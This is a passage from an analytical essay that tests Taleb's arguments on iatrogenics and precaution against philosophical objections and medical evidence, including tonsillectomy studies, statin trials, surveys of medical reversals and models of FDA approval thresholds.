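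On this principle, someone can consistently oppose both raising and lowering intelligence, because either change might damage a way of life that people value. Nebel calls this a "merely partial rescue", since the benefits of a change may still outweigh the damage. The principle also protects only things that have value. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Many people would say that the existing rule gives no reason to refuse.

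After Nebel's objection, the reversal test is still a good way to ask for reasons, but a person who fails to show that the status quo has better consequences isn't necessarily biased. The objection is of limited help to Taleb. It could support preserving an old forest or a long-standing custom because people may value these things for themselves, but they don't value slightly raised blood pressure that way, and Taleb's case against treating it rests on hidden harm.

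Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord should modify the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also thinks that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet this burden, and overestimated the range of circumstances in which the test is useful.

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for continuous quantities, such as a dose or a lifespan, whereas a decision to invade a country has no obvious opposite. They also describe a case where the status quo is a real local optimum for equality. If a person has average welfare, making that person either better or worse off makes society less equal. The test remains useful against someone who objects to both more and less of something without saying why, but it is much less useful for the yes-or-no decisions to which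 people often apply Taleb's rule.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb has a stronger defence of leaving things alone that does not assume the present is the best possible state. He and his colleagues argue that if an action might severely harm the public as a whole, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this precautionary principle only when an entire system might be ruined, with human extinction as the clearest example.

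Part of their argument concerns repeated risks. If each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin after n exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the cumulative risk is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. A society that accepts every such risk because it is small will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

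Taleb and colleagues also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when harm could be permanent. They treat permanent harm as infinite, so even a tiny probability of it makes the expected harm infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh that. They are most worried about fat-tailed risks, where a single event can do more damage than all the others combined. Close connections between countries or markets make such events more likely, because a local failure can spread.

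This argument has a narrow scope. Taleb and colleagues allow cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power because an accident would be local. Their argument also excludes vaccination, and antibiotics if used on a limited scale. Outside ruin problems, they write, precaution "is not decisive and can be balanced against other considerations". The argument therefore gives little support to the iatrogenics rule in everyday medicine. A bad drug can kill many patients, but the harm doesn't spread to people who never took it, and regulators can withdraw the drug.

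Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they fear could spread uncontrollably and endanger the whole food system. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia objects that their scenario ignores biological realities. Taleb and colleagues answer such critics by comparing them to a carpenter asked about the odds at roulette, whose expertise is in the wrong field. But probability theory can show how a risk accumulates only once there is reason to believe the risk exists, and whether a modified gene could spread through the world's crops is a question for biologists.

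The same paper discusses golden rice, a clear example of how inaction can cause harm. Scientists developed the rice to supply a precursor of vitamin A to poor people who lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues say that using the threat of famine to justify genetically modified crops is like urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. They note that golden rice has alternatives, including ordinary vitamin fortification. This is a good answer where people receive those alternatives, but the deficiency continues to harm people who don't.

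### When inaction is the dangerous choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally to precautionary principles because inaction carries risks too. Banning a medicine or a source of energy can also lead to deaths, so anyone who applied such a principle consistently would have to reject the ban as well as the product. Taleb and colleagues respond to a different point of Sunstein's, that people wrongly believe nature is benign. They reply that nature's record of avoiding ruin matters, not whether it is benign, and that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin.

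Limiting the principle to ruin answers much of Sunstein's objection, since most decisions not to act endanger only a limited number of people. It doesn't help when inaction could also be ruinous. Suppose diverting an asteroid carries a one-in-a-million chance of global disaster, and leaving it alone carries a one-in-a-thousand chance. If disaster counts as infinitely bad, both options have infinite expected harm. Diverting the asteroid is clearly better, but we can see this only by comparing the probabilities, which the appeal to infinite harm was supposed to make unnecessary. The formula for repeated risks applies equally to a danger that people leave in place year after year.

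Taleb and colleagues recognize that existing activities can carry a risk of ruin, but they distrust remedies that add something new to a system. They would rather remove the source of the danger or put up barriers to stop it spreading. This can require large changes. They argue, for instance, that people who doubt climate models should want stricter climate policies, because greater uncertainty raises the chance of ruin.

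Taleb called for action early in the coronavirus pandemic. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) published *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* on 26 January 2020, when China had already restricted travel for tens of millions of people but the virus had reached many other countries. They described its spread as an extreme fat-tailed process caused by greater connectivity, and urged early restrictions on movement. In *What is Being Done, and What Can be Done*, Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam proposed isolating whole infected communities while supplying them with food and medical care.

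These were major interventions, and nobody had yet proved that their benefits would be large. A government that read the iatrogenics rule literally would have waited for proof, while one that followed the precautionary principle would have acted. Taleb can reconcile the two by treating mass travel as the intervention and restrictions as its removal. But then the verdict depends on which state counts as the default, and people can disagree about that on almost any policy.

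Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes inaction as literally fatal. He likens building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched and they survive. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x must be below about 97%. Bostrom's later models allow for safety research and often favour a short pause before launch, and he does not think the analysis implies a policy on its own. The main objection is that he counts only people alive now. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes him for leaving out future generations and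 for not mentioning consent. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence accepts the risk on everyone's behalf.

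## Medical evidence: what Taleb cited, what he left out and what delay costs

The arguments over the status quo do not establish how much harm doctors cause or how much they prevent. Taleb takes much of his evidence from medicine, and some reviewers accused him of choosing it to suit his case.

### The charge of selective evidence

Stolyarov calls the medical chapters anecdotal and out of date, and says Taleb ignores the defeat of smallpox, polio, tuberculosis, cholera and bubonic plague. He also objects to Taleb questioning whether the long rise in life expectancy was real or desirable. He concedes that doctors may prescribe too many psychiatric drugs to children.

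The *Times Higher Education* review of *Antifragile* (2012) is more favorable to the idea of iatrogenics, which the reviewer extends to politicians and their wars. But the reviewer objects that Taleb states opinions without support, scatters examples where one clear explanation would do, and doesn't show where a proposition works and where it fails. The last fault matters most for the iatrogenics rule, since a doctor needs to know which patients it covers.

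Derek Hennecke (2014), who ran a company that develops drug formulations, accused Taleb of "cherry-picked facts". His criticism is hardly independent, since he had a commercial interest and repeats Stolyarov's examples almost item for item. But he adds the argument that Taleb's logic would rule out vaccines, because nobody can show that a given vaccination will save a given person.

Taleb doesn't draw that conclusion, and his precautionary principle doesn't restrict vaccination. But someone who applies the severity principle to symptoms would leave a healthy child unvaccinated, because the child has none. Suppose that one unvaccinated person in ten catches a disease and that it kills 30% of those infected. A healthy unvaccinated person then has a 3% chance of dying from it, which is a serious risk even without symptoms. The break-even model can handle this if s stands for the danger a person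 faces and not for how ill the person is now. Some of medicine's largest successes came from treating people who felt well, so leaving out such cases makes the rule look simpler than it is.

### The tonsillectomy study

The study of children that Stolyarov dismisses as old is better evidence than he suggests, though for a limited point. In the 1930s the American Child Health Association took a random sample of 1,000 New York schoolchildren. The blog Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011) quotes an account of the study in *Tracking Medicine*, by the health researcher John Wennberg. About 60% of the children had already had their tonsils out. School doctors examined the rest and recommended the operation for nearly half. The association then sent the children they had passed as healthy to a second group of doctors, who recommended surgery for 40% of them. A third group examined the remaining children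 and recommended surgery for 44%. By the end, only 65 of the original 1,000 children had neither had the operation nor been told they needed it.

If the first doctors had found the children who needed surgery, the later ones should have found very few, but the rate hardly moved. Doctors who chose 45% of the remaining children at random in each round would have left about 17% after three rounds, and the actual figure was 65 out of roughly 400, or 16%. Each group of doctors may have picked the worst tonsils it saw, even if those were healthy, rather than guessing. In either case, a child's chance of an operation had little to do with need.

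The repeated examinations support Taleb's argument that many tonsillectomies were unnecessary. They don't measure how much harm the operations did, because nobody compared children who had the operation with similar children who did not. They also don't rule out that some children needed it.

Later research fills part of this gap. Windfuhr (2016), in *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, reviewed 57 papers, most of them systematic reviews, and concluded that tonsillectomy helps children whose enlarged tonsils disturb their breathing during sleep, though less so if they are obese, but does not help with glue ear, a build-up of fluid behind the eardrum. A 1984 trial had shown that the operation works for children with severe, recurrent throat infections. Windfuhr still wants long trials comparing surgery with antibiotics in patients with repeated tonsillitis,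 which often clears up without an operation.

So the operation that Taleb uses as a warning helps some badly affected children, as his severity principle would predict. Doctors once operated for a cough or a stomach ache, but they no longer do. But chronic disease of the tonsils and adenoids was the second most common diagnosis among children in German hospitals in 2013, with 54,790 cases. Windfuhr warns that even professionals treat the operation as trivial and misjudge the risk of bleeding.

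### Blood pressure, statins and strikes

Taleb uses more recent medical examples in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018), which partly answers the complaint that his cases are old. He claims that treating mildly raised blood pressure shows no benefit, that the benefits of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) do not extend to milder cases, and that deaths did not rise when doctors went on strike.

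The blood pressure claim fits poorly with Taleb's own example of the break-even model, in which a mildly affected patient has a 5% chance of benefiting. It also depends on what "no benefit" means. Suppose that 2% of people with mildly raised pressure die within five years, and that a drug would cut this to 1.7%. The drug would save 30 lives for every 10,000 people treated. In a trial with 4,500 people in each group, we would expect about 90 deaths without the drug and 77 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, researchers would need about 32,000 people in each group. A smaller trial that finds no effect therefore can't show that the drug is useless. It also can't rule out a harm that cancels the benefit, so Taleb's caution isn't unreasonable where only small trials exist.

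The statin claim conflates proportional and absolute benefit. Suppose that a statin lowers everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. A 20% risk then falls by 5 percentage points, and a 4% risk falls by 1 point. The proportional benefit is the same for both patients, but the absolute benefit is one-fifth as large for the patient at lower risk. Taleb would be right that doctors can't expect the same absolute benefit in both. But in this example the benefit rises linearly with risk, rather than accelerating steeply as he draws it, and the low-risk patient should still take the drug if its expected harm is smaller than the benefit of a 1-point reduction in risk.

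Researchers have measured much of that harm. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) pooled individual participants' records from large double-blind trials, where neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the statin. According to an editorial on the results, *New Statin-Safety Reassurance*, 19 of the trials compared a statin with a placebo, with 123,940 participants and a median follow-up of 4.5 years. Reith and colleagues checked 66 side effects that manufacturers list on their labels and found a statistically significant excess for only four.

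The clearest of these was an abnormal result on a common liver test. It occurred in 0.30% of people a year on a statin and 0.22% on a placebo, an excess of about 9 people in every 10,000 each year. Over five years, that is about 45 extra abnormal tests per 10,000 people, compared with 100 fewer heart attacks in the low-risk example above. An abnormal test is also usually much less serious than a heart attack.

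These results don't cover everything that H should include, because Reith and colleagues left out effects their collaboration had already studied, including muscle symptoms and diabetes. The editorial also questions how far the findings extend to South Asian patients. Taleb's worry about slow damage still applies after 4.5 years, but the trials were large enough to detect an excess of only 5 people in 10,000 a year for another group of liver tests.

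People can overestimate iatrogenic harm as well as overlook it. Manufacturers compiled their lists of side effects mainly from studies without random assignment or blinding, in which any illness that follows a pill may be mistaken for a side effect. According to the editorial, worry about side effects is a major reason why patients refuse statins or stop taking them early. Some of those patients will have heart attacks that the drug would have prevented.

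Taleb's evidence from strikes is the thinnest of the three. He acknowledges that it is sparse, with only five cases, and cites a study of nurses' strikes that points the other way. The doctors' strikes are also hard to interpret because striking doctors commonly keep emergency care going and postpone planned operations. Deaths from surgical complications then fall immediately, but a patient whose cancer operation is delayed may die a year or two after the strike, when deaths are no longer being counted. If deaths stay level for a few weeks, that is some evidence that patients can safely wait that long for less urgent care, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if they never received it. Nor is it evidence against emergency treatment, which Taleb favours anyway.

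### Practices that trials overturned

Taleb has much better support in a survey he could not have cited in 2012. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, which are established practices that prove no better in a randomised trial than older or less intensive care. They searched fifteen years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials of medical practices, or 13%.

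That percentage understates the result, because 1,373 of the trials tested new practices and so couldn't be reversals. Of the 1,644 trials that tested something doctors were already doing, 24% contradicted it.

Some of the practices did harm. Many guidelines recommended tight, thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial with more than 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, but 5% of wearers had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. Another trial compared immediate delivery with waiting when a woman's waters broke a few weeks early. Waiting did not increase infections in the newborns, and fewer of them had trouble breathing. Surgeons were operating on more than 465,000 Americans a year for torn knee cartilage when a trial in patients who also had arthritis found that surgery had no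 significant advantage over starting with physical therapy.

Examples like the knee operation fit Taleb's picture of overtreatment in conditions that aren't life-threatening. Others don't, because 45 of the reversals came from critical care and 80 from heart disease. For example, patients whose hearts had stopped did worse when a machine compressed their chests than when people did it by hand. Of the patients treated with the machine, 5.8% survived to leave hospital, compared with 9.9% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Only 3.1% left with good brain function, compared with 7.5%. Taleb is willing to try anything on a dying patient, but although a severe condition leaves more room for benefit, it doesn't make a particular treatment work. This matters especially when an effective treatment already exists.

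Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only three journals, whose editors may favour surprising results, and that they accepted each trial team's own reading of its findings. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and there was no review for the other 78. A reversal also does not necessarily mean that a practice is useless. One entry concerns yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In a trial of about 161,000 women, those offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the margin of error ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out.

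The 24% also cannot be generalized to medicine as a whole, because researchers seldom run an expensive trial of a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg. The rate also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, reports 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

The survey is still good evidence for Taleb's view of the burden of proof. Doctors had adopted hundreds of practices based on weak studies or a plausible mechanism, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new treatments before doctors adopt them widely. Only 9% of the reversals came from trials funded only by industry, though industry funds more than a third of registered trials. Companies have little reason to look for faults in a product that already sells. But the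 survey counts only one kind of mistake, and would not include a useful treatment that doctors ignored for twenty years or that a regulator turned down.

### Putting a figure on the cost of inaction

Drug regulators face both kinds of mistake with every decision. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, which statisticians call a Type I error, or reject one that does, a Type II error. By convention, researchers design a trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the drug is for a fatal cancer or a mild complaint. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the threshold should be if the aim were to keep the total expected harm to patients as low as possible. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

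Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper of the same title. They assume that a new drug is equally likely to be effective or to be useless with side effects. N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. The cost per person is c₁ for taking a useless drug and c₂ for going without an effective one. If α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting an effective one, then:

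expected cost = ½(αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½(βNc₂ + γnNc₂)

The first bracket applies if the drug is useless, and contains the harm to the public after a wrong approval and the harm to people who took the drug in the trial. The second applies if the drug works, and contains the loss from a wrong rejection and the loss from delay, since everyone with the disease has to wait while researchers recruit and treat more volunteers. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the loss from delay in a trial with 1,000 people in each group is 4% of the loss from rejecting the drug outright.

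They took the costs from a national study of the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Side effects get 0.07 for every drug. The cost of missing an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and disability among the people who have it. A computer then finds the trial size and the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold (α) |
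|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the 2019 version, the best threshold is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is deadlier, and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

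The formula also estimates the harm from using the wrong threshold. For pancreatic cancer, a conventional trial with 1,345 people in each group and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug has an expected harm equal to about 1,300 people losing their health entirely. The best design, with 1,027 in each group, reduces this to about 690. Most of the difference comes from effective drugs that the conventional trial would miss.

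A simpler rule lies behind these thresholds. If p is the probability that the drug works, given the trial's results, the regulator should:

approve if p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁

For pancreatic cancer, this means approving a drug that has more than a 9% chance of working. The threshold is 58% for prostate cancer and 93% for mild anaemia, which has a severity of only 0.005. The burden of proof therefore shifts from the drug's maker to the doubters as the disease becomes more deadly, which is close to what Taleb recommends. If a regulator also required the expected benefit to be ten times the expected harm, the drug for pancreatic cancer would need a 50% chance of working.

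Montazerhodjat and Lo's results agree with Taleb partly because they share an assumption. They use the same figure for side effects in every disease, just as Taleb draws harm as a horizontal line, so the threshold was bound to loosen as severity rose. They also show how far it should move. The critics have a point here too, because a uniform standard harms the sickest patients the most.

The 28% figure for the deadliest diseases is probably too high. Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₂ equal to the whole severity of the disease, which treats an effective drug as if it were a cure, but many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c₂ would be about 0.07. They calculate a best threshold of 4.5% for a form of pneumonia with that severity and a similarly small number of patients, which is still looser than the convention but far below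 28%.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA worries far more about errors of commission than errors of omission, partly because it wants to avoid blame if a drug turns out to be dangerous. Patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it would have saved them. The FDA's attitude resembles that of the parents in the vaccination experiments who feared causing a death more than allowing one.

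The FDA has sometimes moved faster for serious diseases, and some of these faster approvals were mistakes of the kind that a looser standard would make more common. In 2008 it gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer. Later research found that the drug did not help these patients live longer, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that the treatment had cost $88,000 a year per patient. Montazerhodjat and Lo count only harm to health, so a regulator who also counted the cost of treatment would set a stricter threshold than theirs.
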